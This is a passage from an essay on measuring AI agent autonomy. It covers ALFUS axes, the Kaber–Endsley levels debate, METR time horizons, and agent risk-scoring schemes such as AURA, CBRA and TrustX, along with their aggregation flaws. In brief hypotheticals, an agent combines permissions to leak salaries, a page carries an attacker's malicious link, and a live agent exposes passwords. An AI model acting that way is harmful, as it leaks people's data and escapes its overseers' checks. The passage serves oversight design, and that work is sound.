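A level also goes out of date when circumstances change. A company like ExxonMobil can change a system's permission level as its safeguards change, and a label fixed at the time of sale would not reflect those changes.

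### Kaber, Endsley and the use of levels in design

The strongest reason to keep levels is that people who design automation often need to discuss a system that doesn't exist yet and so has no usage data. This argument recurs in an exchange in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Two of the participants, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, had published a set of automation levels together in 1999.

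Kaber's article questioned how well evidence supports such levels and how much they help designers. From a level, a designer can learn which jobs belong to the person and which to the machine, but not how the person will cope. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, a talk that reviews the exchange, Kaber (2019) proposes keeping the levels but adding to each a detailed account of the operator's performance, workload and awareness of the situation in normal and abnormal conditions. He works through the SAE driving levels as an example.

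According to Kaber's summary, Endsley replied that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model. In her own model, the level of automation is one variable among others, such as the interface. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an approach in which the designer chooses a level of automation for each function and decides when it applies. Her levels run from fully manual work to full autonomy, with several kinds of assistance between them.

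Endsley (2017) cares about the amount of automation because of what *From Here to Autonomy* calls the automation conundrum: the more automated and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators notice and the less able they are to take over. To study that effect or design around it, researchers need a way to state how much of the work they have automated. Frequent interruptions by experienced Claude Code users may be a sign that those users still pay attention, but a count of interruptions doesn't include the problems they failed to notice.

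Other contributors were divided. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design or operation of highly automated systems. According to Kaber, Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. That is a serious criticism for designers, but buyers and regulators may want a way to classify systems.

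Kaber ultimately recommends the 1999 levels when a team is first working out which jobs a person and a machine could each do, and his more detailed levels when it designs the system. Once people are using the system, he recommends observing how they and the automation negotiate tasks as circumstances change. Results from use can then improve the levels for the next design.

This division of labour removes much of the conflict with the Defense Science Board. Its task force objected to treating a level as a property of a vehicle or a target for its development, but accepted that Sheridan's levels could describe how a person and a machine were working together at a particular time. They still disagree over whether levels help or mislead designers, and settling that would require comparing design teams that use levels with teams that don't.

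### A range, or a level for each function

A range is short enough for people to use before they buy a product, and it shows that the product has no single level, but it doesn't show how often each level occurs. Suppose two programmers each use the same agent for four hours. One spends half an hour at level 4 and the rest at level 1, while the other spends three and a half hours at level 4 and the rest at level 1. The range is 1 to 4 in both cases.

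Adding the share of time the system spends at each level would fix this, an idea similar to the statistics Huang and colleagues suggested. The manufacturer couldn't list those shares on a new product because they depend on the customer. After a month, a company could calculate them from its own logs and compare them with what it had intended to allow.

Giving each function its own level addresses the Defense Science Board's point that a system can be at several levels at once. The example below applies the user-role levels to an imaginary agent that maintains payroll software.

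| Function | In a test copy | In the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 5 | 5 |
| Editing files | 5 | 3 |
| Running commands | 4 | 1 |
| Emailing staff | 1 | 1 |

The agent has no overall level, but each entry is specific enough for an engineer to build into the software and a manager to check. The two columns also preserve Endsley's point that a designer has to decide when each level applies. However, the description is longer, and people have to agree on the list of functions. "Running commands" may be too broad, for example, since one command lists the files in a folder and another deletes them.

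A list of functions can also hide what happens when an agent combines them. An agent at level 5 both for reading every payroll file and for sending requests to any website could publish the whole staff's salaries, even though each permission might look harmless by itself. Bradshaw and colleagues argue more generally that designers have to understand the work as a whole before they divide it up. The person who fills in the table therefore has to consider the functions together as well as one at a time.

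## Can the three factors be told apart in a software agent?

An engineer might give a payroll agent one set of permissions for a test copy and another for the live system, treating them as two environments for the same task. A colleague might object that editing live payroll records is a different task, because a mistake there changes people's wages. If they each filled in an ALFUS profile, the engineer would record under environment the same difficulty that the colleague would record under task.

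The ALFUS working group had this problem even with vehicles, where the boundary between a machine's job and its surroundings looks clearer.

### Where the task ends

Huang and colleagues describe a mission as an operation in a particular environment, and point out that an environment matters only in relation to a mission. An ocean thousands of miles away, for example, makes no difference to a vehicle crossing a field. They describe a spectrum that starts with irrelevant or harmless surroundings, then moves to the operating space, such as the rubble pile in a search, and then to the objects of the mission within that space, such as walls a robot has to avoid or victims it has to find. The spectrum ends with the operation itself, which may not depend on the surroundings at all.

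A buried victim is hard to classify because she is both part of the rubble pile and the reason for the search. The group wanted guidelines for deciding whether such a difficulty belongs to the mission or the environment, but had not written any by 2007. Without them, an evaluator can count the same thing twice. For example, how well a vehicle understands its surroundings is an environmental metric, but Huang and colleagues note that it can also add to a task's uncertainty, which raises mission complexity.

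If the group had gone ahead and merged the two axes, nobody would have to decide which one the victim belongs to. But a simple search in thick smoke could then get the same score as a complicated search in clear air, and a buyer couldn't tell from the score whether to look for better sensors or better planning software.

The group also disagreed about whether a task's complexity depends on who does it. Some participants argued that people and machines may divide the same task into different subtasks, so the ALFUS count of subtasks would depend on the performer. Others replied that a mission's requirements are the same whether a person or a machine meets them. Huang and colleagues left the dispute open, but parts of their framework favour the first side. They write that the way a task breaks down depends on how the system is configured, and they list requirements for human independence among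 the things that can make a mission complex. Removing the operator could therefore raise the scores for both human independence and mission complexity.

### The solution ratio

The group's general measure of environmental complexity was the solution ratio:

*solution ratio = possible choices ÷ correct choices*

A robot in the middle of a flat, open field can move in any direction without harming its mission, so every choice is correct and the ratio is 1. The ratio rises as correct choices become rarer. If there are none, it is infinite. A robot that has broken down has no choices of any kind, which gives 0 ÷ 0, and the group called that undefined. (The group's table of reference levels uses the ratio the other way up, so that a low number there means a difficult environment.)

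Suppose an AI agent has to cancel a hotel booking on a web page with 40 clickable elements, 2 of which lead to the cancellation form. The ratio of all clickable elements to correct ones is 40 ÷ 2 = 20, so an agent clicking at random would choose correctly one time in twenty.

Now suppose the user wants to see a photograph of the hotel, and 10 of the 40 elements open one. The ratio falls to 4, although the page hasn't changed. If the page doesn't offer what the user wants, the ratio is infinite. Huang and colleagues present the ratio as a generic approach that doesn't depend on the system, but they define a correct choice as one that meets the mission's objectives, so the task is part of the measure.

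The number of possible choices also depends on what the agent can do. The figure of 40 applies to an agent that can only click. An agent that can also type any web address or run its own code has far more choices, while one that can send requests directly to the hotel's booking system may have only a handful. The same website could have a different ratio for each of these agents.

The ratio also doesn't measure how bad a wrong choice is. If an attacker adds one malicious link to the page, the ratio rises only from 20 to 20.5, even if clicking that link would do more damage than clicking all 38 other wrong elements.

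Two environments with the same ratio can differ in how hard it is to carry out the correct choice. In the group's example, a railway and a tunnel through rubble each offer one way forward, so both have a ratio of 1. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed adding a level of difficulty, which runs from open space to a passage the vehicle physically can't get through. A bridge 5% wider than the vehicle might count as highly restrictive. This helps, but makes the measure depend on the vehicle's width as well as the bridge's.

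It is also unclear how to combine the ratios when a job has several stages. The group wanted the score for a whole environment to be cumulative but gave no formula. If the hotel booking has three pages, each with a ratio of 20, adding the ratios gives 60 and multiplying them gives 8,000. The product at least has a clear meaning, since an agent clicking at random would need 8,000 attempts on average to complete all three pages without a mistake.

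The ratio is still useful for comparing two environments when the task and the agent stay the same. If the hotel redesigns its page to have 10 elements, 2 of them still correct, the ratio falls from 20 to 5. Only the page has changed, so an evaluator can use the drop to measure how much simpler the page has become for this agent and this booking.

### The performer's equipment

The narrow bridge also shows why the group considered a fourth axis. A large vehicle may cross a ditch more easily than a small one but be unable to use a narrow bridge. Huang and colleagues note that a faster processor, a camera with a wider view or a longer arm can also affect the mission and environment scores. They considered leaving such differences inside the existing axes or recording them on a separate "performer" axis.

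An AI agent's equipment includes its model, its memory, its tools and the software that connects them. Scoring equipment on a separate axis would let an evaluator give a code repository the same complexity score for every agent and record the agents' differences on the equipment axis.

Equipment is harder to separate from surroundings in a software agent than in a robot. A robot's arm is clearly distinct from the objects around it, but network access both gives a software agent a new ability and adds millions of web pages to its surroundings. A password similarly lets the agent act on a service it couldn't reach before.

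One workable convention would be to count whatever an agent carries from job to job as equipment, and whatever an organisation supplies for a particular job as environment. The model and its memory software would be equipment, and the password to one company's repository would be environment. A web browser could count as either, so the evaluator would have to record the choice. Otherwise, two evaluators could give identical agents different profiles.

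### One coding job in three settings

The following example is illustrative. A coding agent receives the instruction "upgrade this library and make the tests pass" in three settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Disposable copy | The same disposable copy | Live repository that other engineers use |
| Network access and secrets, such as passwords | None | None | Both |
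| Human involvement | A person approves every command | None until the agent finishes | None until the agent finishes |
| What changes from the previous setting | | Human independence | Environment, the agent's tools and arguably the task |

The files, tools and instruction are the same in A and B, so almost the only change is in human independence. If the agent succeeded in 80% of attempts in A and 60% in B, it would be reasonable to attribute the drop to the loss of the approver.

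Even here, the approver may do more than give permission. If they refuse a command and explain that the company no longer uses that package server, the agent learns something about its environment. To the agent, that answer is much like a helpful error message from a failed test. ALFUS has the same ambiguity, because it lists human interaction among the metrics for a dynamic environment.

The change from B to C affects much more. Other engineers may edit files while the agent is working, which makes the job harder, but the agent can now read the library's upgrade notes online, which makes it easier. The secrets let the agent log in to other services, where a mistake could do serious damage. The job could therefore become both easier and more dangerous.

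The task has arguably changed too, even though the instruction is identical. In a disposable copy, the user may only want the tests to pass, but in the live repository they presumably also want the agent not to overwrite a colleague's work or publish the passwords. An evaluator can keep the task the same by writing those conditions into the instruction in all three settings, including the two where the agent could hardly break them.

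An engineer could also divide the move from B to C into smaller steps by turning on network access first, then adding the secrets, and then switching to the live repository. It would still be unclear whether to call each step a change of environment or equipment, but the engineer could measure its effect without deciding. This is much harder with a rubble pile, because nobody can restore the pile between attempts and change just one feature.

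### Complexity as a number of steps

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) tried to put the complexity of very different tasks on one scale. They collected 43 benchmarks (sets of test tasks for agents) with 72,342 tasks in all, and matched a sample of the tasks to the kinds of work people do in the United States.

They measured complexity from recordings of agents at work. A procedure grouped low-level actions, such as individual clicks, into meaningful steps, and a task's complexity was the number of its smallest steps. For example, navigating the menus of a travel website is a level 2 task, and implementing a reinforcement-learning algorithm is a level 14 task.

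Wang and colleagues then define an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task it can complete, from start to finish and without human help, at or above a chosen success rate:

*autonomy = the highest complexity level at which success rate ≥ threshold*

Most of the other frameworks would call this capability, since it gives no information about how much freedom anyone allows the agent.

The formula can also produce odd results. Suppose the threshold is 80% and an agent succeeds at 95% of level 1 tasks, 90% at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 85% at level 4. Its autonomy is 4, although it misses the threshold at level 3. Wang and colleagues require statistical confidence in the success rate, which guards against a few lucky results but not against a real drop at level 3. That drop would suggest that something other than the number of steps, perhaps the environment, made the level 3 tasks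 hard.

They found that success fell sharply with complexity even in software engineering, where agents did best and benchmark tasks are most plentiful. Agents showed greater autonomy in design work. Outside computer, business and office work, most domains had few or no tasks above complexity 6, so a low autonomy level there may mean only that nobody had tested the agents on harder tasks. Agents were better at self-contained reasoning and producing work than at finding information or coordinating with others.

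Comparing models was harder because different benchmarks usually tested different agents. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, Claude models had an advantage over GPT models, particularly on tasks of medium complexity. OpenHands also had an advantage over SWE-agent. Both are software frameworks that turn a model into a coding agent. Wang and colleagues caution that these advantages may not hold at every level of complexity. The framework result is evidence for a performer axis because it suggests that the software around the model can affect how well an agent does on the same kind of task.

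The study is less helpful for separating task from environment. Wang and colleagues take their account of complexity from a 1986 paper by Robert Wood, which divides it into the number of distinct steps, how they depend on one another, and uncertainty or change in the surroundings. Under this definition, a changing environment is part of the task's complexity. Wang and colleagues found the last two parts hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions, so they measure mainly the number of steps and largely leave the environment out. On this scale, settings B and C in the coding example would have the same complexity if the agent took the same steps in both.

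Their measure may also depend on the performer. They criticise human completion time as a measure of complexity because it mixes the demands of a task with the ability of the people who did it. Counting meaningful steps instead of clicks removes some differences between agents, but the steps still come from agents' own recordings, and an agent that takes a roundabout route may record more of them.

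As a check, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether tasks at one level were more complex than tasks at the level below, and it agreed in only 82.6% of comparisons. Some of the published examples also look doubtful. Retrieving the documentation for a program's interface is at level 6, above logging in to a phone system and retrieving information about how its contacts are related, which is at level 5.

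### Task length and messiness

The research organisation METR uses human time as its measure of how demanding a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person anything from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to the results:

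*chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, so *h* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled in "messier" conditions, for example when they got no clear feedback. They listed sixteen factors that might make real work harder than a benchmark and counted how many were present in each of the longer tasks. The table shows one way to sort some of these factors.

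| Mostly about the surroundings | Mostly about the task | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|
| They change even if the agent does nothing | The situation is novel | The agent must coordinate with others in real time |
| The agent can't easily restore the starting state | The instructions leave some requirements unstated | The agent must gather information it couldn't have known beforehand |
| Opponents exploit weak play | The agent must improve its own general performance | The agent could make an irreversible mistake |

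The last factor in the table shows how closely the categories can be linked. It applies if a fairly weak worker with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making a serious mistake that can't be undone in the first half of the job. That chance depends on the environment, the task and the hypothetical worker's skill.

Kwa and colleagues found that, after allowing for task length, each extra point of messiness reduced success rates by roughly 8.1%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ systematically in how hard they are for agents, and a single grade for length would not reflect this. The agents worked without human help throughout, so differences in human involvement can't explain the result.

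The effect doesn't show that the environment was responsible, though, because the total messiness score combines environmental factors with others. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few were both short and messy, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them. The tasks also covered a narrow range of messiness. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

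Messiness did not appear to slow progress. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. A messier environment may therefore lower an agent's score at a given time without changing how quickly scores rise with newer agents.

The study also provides evidence on whether a task's complexity depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of real jobs from their own code repository to both outside contractors and the engineers who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and AI models failed all thirty attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the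 maintainers' times would.

If time measures complexity, the same job was up to eighteen times as complex for a contractor as for the maintainers. Some ALFUS participants thought that a mission's requirements stay the same regardless of who performs it. They could reply that ten files needed comments in either case, and that the maintainers were faster because of what they already knew. That reply is reasonable, but the evaluator then needs somewhere else to record the performer's knowledge, such as the fourth axis.

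### METR's later horizons

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and report that the last point on METR's chart is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026. METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

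The sixteen hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time for which people can leave an agent alone. METR's calculation ignores how long the agent takes, and the agent fails half the tasks of that length. In the 2025 study, the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. The horizon is therefore better evidence of capability than of how much human involvement an agent needs in use.

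Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how well the time a task takes humans matches its difficulty for AI. Difficulty, which they estimated from the AI results, generally increased with human time but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve relating difficulty to human time predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They note that 29% of the task times are experts' estimates, because METR couldn't obtain valid measurements.

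The tasks also cover a limited range of environments. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), software could score every task in METR's original set automatically, and reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is most effective on this kind of task. Kwa and colleagues note that none of the tasks required an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. A long horizon on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would cope when colleagues keep changing its files.

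### Changing one factor at a time

Kwa and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes close to holding the task fixed while changing the environment. An agent had to search through folders of research papers to answer a question about one report. In the modified version, they replaced folder names with random numbers and gave files meaningless names such as "final". They compared OpenAI's o1 model and human workers on both versions.

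| Version | o1's success rate | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original file names | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled file names | 50% | 53 minutes |

Scrambling the names more than doubled the time people needed, but o1 did better, seemingly because Kwa and colleagues had also changed the instruction. The original instruction called the "ARA report" the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing, and guessed. The new instruction left out the name, so o1 searched more widely.

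The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the environment. It also covered only one search task, with about a hundred runs across the two versions. If the runs were split evenly, the difference of 16 percentage points would be about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. But the result makes it doubtful that people and agents find the same surroundings difficult. An evaluator who graded the two versions by how long people took would have predicted the opposite of o1's result.

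A full factorial test, which tries every combination of the factors, would give better evidence. For the coding job, the evaluator might choose two settings for each factor:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Upgrade a library that one file uses | Upgrade a library that forty files use |
| Environment | Nobody else touches the repository | A script edits other files every few minutes |
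| Human help | None | A person answers up to three questions |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. Testing two sets of tools as well, to include the performer's equipment, would give 16. Each task would need the same instruction and test of success in every condition, so that changes in wording didn't affect the comparison. Helpers would need a script so that some didn't give better answers than others. The evaluator could use fake passwords and disposable copies to imitate a live repository without risking a real one.

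The invented success rates below show what such a test could reveal for one of the two tasks.

| | No help | Three questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet repository | 80% | 85% |
| Changing repository | 50% | 80% |

The changing repository lowers the agent's performance by 30 percentage points when it works alone but by only 5 when it can ask questions. Statisticians call this difference of 25 points an interaction. It would mean that nobody could predict the effect of a difficult environment without knowing how much help the agent had. Environment and human help would still be distinct factors, since the evaluator changed each separately. ALFUS can describe such a case with separate scores, though the environment score by itself would be a poor predictor of the agent's performance.

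An interaction between two factors takes about four times as many runs to detect as an equally large effect of one factor. With success rates near 50% and the usual 5% significance test, an evaluator would need about 784 runs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of one factor, and about 3,136 to detect a 10-point interaction. These figures assume independent runs. Repeated attempts at the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so the evaluator would need many different repositories and probably more runs.

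Some combinations of task and environment can't exist. An agent can't agree on a release date with another team if the environment contains no other team. An evaluator could vary how quickly the other team replies and how cooperative it is, but couldn't remove the team without changing the task.

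## Can the separate scores be combined into one level?

An evaluator who scores task, environment and human involvement separately will probably still be asked for one number. ALFUS already averages the metrics within each axis. The working group sketched a spreadsheet to automate this, and its one worked example shows how easily the arithmetic can go wrong.

### The spreadsheet

The example is a mission to scout a route, which the spreadsheet divides into smaller and smaller tasks. One of the smallest is moving to a standoff position. It scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. Huang and colleagues combine the two scores like this:

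*(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8*

The spreadsheet divides the sum of the weighted scores by the number of metrics. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, here 2.2, which would give about 7.1. With the spreadsheet's method, a task that scores 10 on both metrics gets (10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11, although the scale ends at 10. The spreadsheet then averages the results again for each larger task, up to the whole mission. If the same weights applied at two more stages, a perfect score would rise to 12.1 and then to 13.3.

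This is easy to fix by dividing by the total weight, as Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) do in *AURA*, a method for scoring the risk of an AI agent's actions. Their result always stays between 0 and 100. Huang and colleagues ask elsewhere whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and for now they allow metrics only weights of 0 and 1, which would rule out the 1.2 in their own example.

Correct division doesn't settle what the weights should be, and reasonable weights can reverse a ranking. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard on which users choose how much an AI model's capability should count against its safety score:

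*score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is capability and *w* is the weight on capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, and another has 70 and 30. With *w* at 0, the combined scores are 90 and 70. With *w* at 0.5, they are 60 and 70, so the second model ranks higher. Both settings are valid and reflect different opinions about how much a capable model should worry people.

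### Three vehicles with the same total

Huang and colleagues asked whether vehicles are comparable if their levels on the three axes add up to the same total. A vehicle with levels of 5 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 5 for human independence totals 15, as do vehicles that score 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6.

For most buyers they would not be, since the design that scores 2 for its environment is no use in level 5 surroundings.

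In an appendix, Huang and colleagues try adding the three axes together. Levels 1 to 3 on each axis count as one point, levels 4 to 6 as two and levels 7 to 9 as three. All three vehicles in the puzzle get six points in total. So does a vehicle with three points for its mission, three for its environment and none for human independence. Level 0 for human independence means remote control, so a vehicle that somebody steers throughout a difficult team mission would get the same overall level as one that does half the work itself.

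Huang and colleagues openly state the hypothesis their scheme depends on, that every step on the three scales carries the same weight. They had no evidence for it, and they say elsewhere that the steps between autonomy levels need not be equal.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this matters, using the psychologist Stanley Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The runner in second place may have finished one second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner in third, so adding places doesn't show how far apart the runners were. Addition makes sense on an interval scale, where equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, and multiplication makes sense on a ratio scale, such as distance or weight.

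If a scale shows only order, an evaluator can, without losing information, renumber it in any way that keeps the order. The table renumbers the three vehicles' levels in two ways, by squaring them and by taking their square roots.

| Mission, environment, human independence | Total of levels | Total of squares | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 75 | 6.71 |
| 7, 2, 6 | 15 | 89 | 6.51 |
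| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 93 | 6.48 |

The balanced vehicle ranks last if the scores are squared before they are added, and first if their square roots are added instead. The tie at 15 results from how the group happened to number its levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix has the same weakness, since it also amounts to adding two ranks.

Adding ranks can be defensible if they stand for something measurable. Krisper describes how the car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks for how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A sum of 7 leads to the least demanding of four safety grades and a sum of 10 to the most demanding. The scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step stands for a multiple of the one below. If every step meant exactly ten times as much, adding ranks would be a shorthand for multiplying the underlying quantities.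 The real steps are much vaguer, and Krisper still considers the method arbitrary. ALFUS, by contrast, has no agreed quantity behind mission complexity.

Part of human independence is measured in minutes of interaction, which an evaluator can combine before converting them to a level. An operator who spends 30 minutes interacting with the system during one two-hour survey and 60 during another has spent 90 of 240 minutes, or 37.5%. That percentage is meaningful however the levels are numbered.

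The working group greyed out the single overall index in its own diagram of the framework because the general consensus was that the index was oversimplified.

### When the lowest score should decide

Huang and colleagues also recognised that averaging scores within one axis is sometimes wrong. A vehicle with poor perception may be unable to carry out complex tactical behaviour, however good its tactics are. If it scores 8 for tactical behaviour and 2 for perception, the average is 5, but it will probably perform more like a 2. They recommend using the lower score in such cases.

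An average is more suitable when strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another. If a company cares only about how long a report takes, an agent that reads slowly can make up the time by writing quickly, but its speed doesn't make up for misreading its sources.

Using the minimum also has the advantage that renumbering doesn't change which score is lowest, provided that the evaluator renumbers all the scales in the same way. But the levels must still be comparable across scales. Someone who takes the lower of a 4 for perception and a 5 for tactics assumes that a 4 on the perception scale is worse than a 5 on the tactics scale.

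For risk scores, where a high number is bad, the equivalent is to use the highest score. Suppose an agent's action has ten equally weighted risks, nine scoring 0.1 and one scoring the maximum of 1. Satta Chiris and Mishra's method gives an average of 19 out of 100, and their sample thresholds automatically approve anything below 30. They also calculate how unevenly the risk is distributed, which comes to 54 out of 100 here, and advise a targeted review when the average is low but the unevenness is high. A company that used the thresholds without the unevenness measure would approve the action automatically.

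Multiplying scores can also hide a severe factor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) calculates a system's risk by multiplying four scores: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its access permissions and how widely it could do harm. If each ran from 1 to 4, a system with one extreme score would get 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, while one with three mildly raised scores would get 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8.

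OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales in its own method for scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents. According to the security company Spektion, the method starts with a conventional severity score out of 10 and adds part of the gap between that score and 10, depending on ten factors such as autonomy. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability with a severity of 6 and half the possible points for the ten factors, it would score 6 + (10 − 6) × 0.5 = 8, before any reduction for safeguards. A low autonomy score therefore can't pull the result below the original severity score, as it could in an average, but the method still adds up ranks for the ten factors.

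### The coding agent's scores

The coding agent that upgrades a library works in a disposable copy with an approver (setting A), in the same copy without an approver (setting B), or in a live repository without an approver but with network access and passwords (setting C). The scores below are invented, and they include a fourth score, for the consequences of a mistake, which is not an axis in ALFUS. The example assumes that the things that make work harder in the live repository and the things that make it easier cancel out, so the environment score stays at 3.

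| Setting | Task | Environment | Human independence | ALFUS total | Consequences | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| C with an approver | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The ALFUS total rises by six when an agent working in a disposable copy no longer has an approver, even though it can hardly hurt anyone there, but doesn't rise when the agent gets live passwords. The three separate ALFUS scores don't reflect the new access either, because none of them covers consequences.

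Adding consequences to the total helps only a little. Setting B and the live repository with an approver now both score 19, but they need different precautions. In B, someone should check the finished work before using it. In the live repository, someone has to read each command before it runs, because checking afterwards may be too late. A manager can tell which precaution is needed from a consequences score of 1 or 7, but not from a total of 19.

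### Fermilab's five levels

People who apply a framework with several axes may keep only one. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, use ALFUS to describe how far Fermilab, a US particle-physics laboratory, has automated the control of its accelerators. They present ALFUS as five levels based on how much human interaction a system needs, from constant involvement at level 0 to minimal involvement at level 4.

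An operator who sets the current in a magnet by hand is at level 0. Level 1 includes scripts that tune a machine to a target and simple feedback controllers. Level 2 covers scans of the particle beam that also search for better settings. Most of these scans are still in development under expert supervision. Most of Fermilab's automation is at level 1 or below.

The five levels have some basis in ALFUS, which lists five reference levels of human involvement and allows programmes to use any axis independently. But someone who read only the Fermilab paper would not learn that ALFUS has two other axes. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), by contrast, reproduces the ALFUS reference table with all three columns.

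Miceli and colleagues put the feedback controllers at level 1, although such a controller measures a machine's state and keeps correcting it with nobody involved in each correction, which might suggest a high grade on a scale of human interaction. They may have chosen level 1 because experts set the targets and often have to come back when conditions drift outside the range they planned for. How far conditions drift is a property of the environment. With a score for that property, the laboratory could distinguish a controller that needs an expert because its task is hard from one that needs an expert because its surroundings keep changing.

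Miceli and colleagues do describe complexity, but with a different tool, a pyramid that rises from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. Most of the laboratory's automation works on the lower two layers, data and information. So they have something like two of the three ALFUS axes, under different names.

Wang and colleagues make the opposite simplification and define autonomy by the complexity of the tasks an agent can finish. "Autonomy level 2" at Fermilab therefore describes how much people have to do, but in their study it describes how many steps a task has.

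### The TrustX tiers

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, keep many more factors and then reduce them to a tier. A reviewer scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the supervision it gets, the systems it can reach, how sensitive its data is and whether people can reverse its actions. The reviewer also assigns one of the five user-role levels from Feng and colleagues. The rule for the tier is:

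- Tier 1, low risk, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2, medium risk, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. User-role levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline agent from low to medium.
- Tier 3, high risk, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at user-role level 5.

Under these rules, the average never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low from medium risk. The average is 1 if every dimension scores 1, and a single score of 2 already puts the agent in tier 2. Apart from the adjustments for the user's role, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores.

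Their example of a decision-support system shows why they wanted this. The system only answers questions and gives advice, and it scores 1 on eight dimensions and 2 on three. But it scores 3 on the remaining dimension because it handles regulated data, such as medical records. The total is 17 and the average about 1.42, which would suggest low risk. The rule instead puts the system in tier 3, where the recommended controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval.

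The result is sensible if a leak of medical records would be serious. But the rule gives the same tier to the example of a fully autonomous agent, which scores 3 on four dimensions and averages 2.33. The reviewer has to go back to the twelve scores to see that the first system mostly needs data protection, while the fully autonomous agent also needs supervision.

A single disputed score can also move an agent up a tier. Liu and colleagues give an agent that makes purchases and payments a score of 1 for its authority to act, and place it in tier 2. But under their rubric, systems that only read or advise score 1, and systems that can execute full transactions score 3. A score of 3 would put the agent in tier 3.

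Small errors add up under such a rule. If a reviewer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, a harmless agent would have a 46% chance of ending up in tier 3. The rule also puts none of the seven example systems in the low tier, not even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept, because the tool remembers its session and can see confidential code. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues expect such tools to be in tier 1.

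They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that critics may find the rule too strict. They answer that low scores elsewhere should never cancel out one serious danger, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. These are good reasons to take the highest score seriously, but weaker reasons to give every system with a 3 the same tier.

None of the twelve dimensions measures how hard the agent's work is, so a competent payroll agent and an incompetent one could get the same tier for the same job.

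### A decision rule instead of a total

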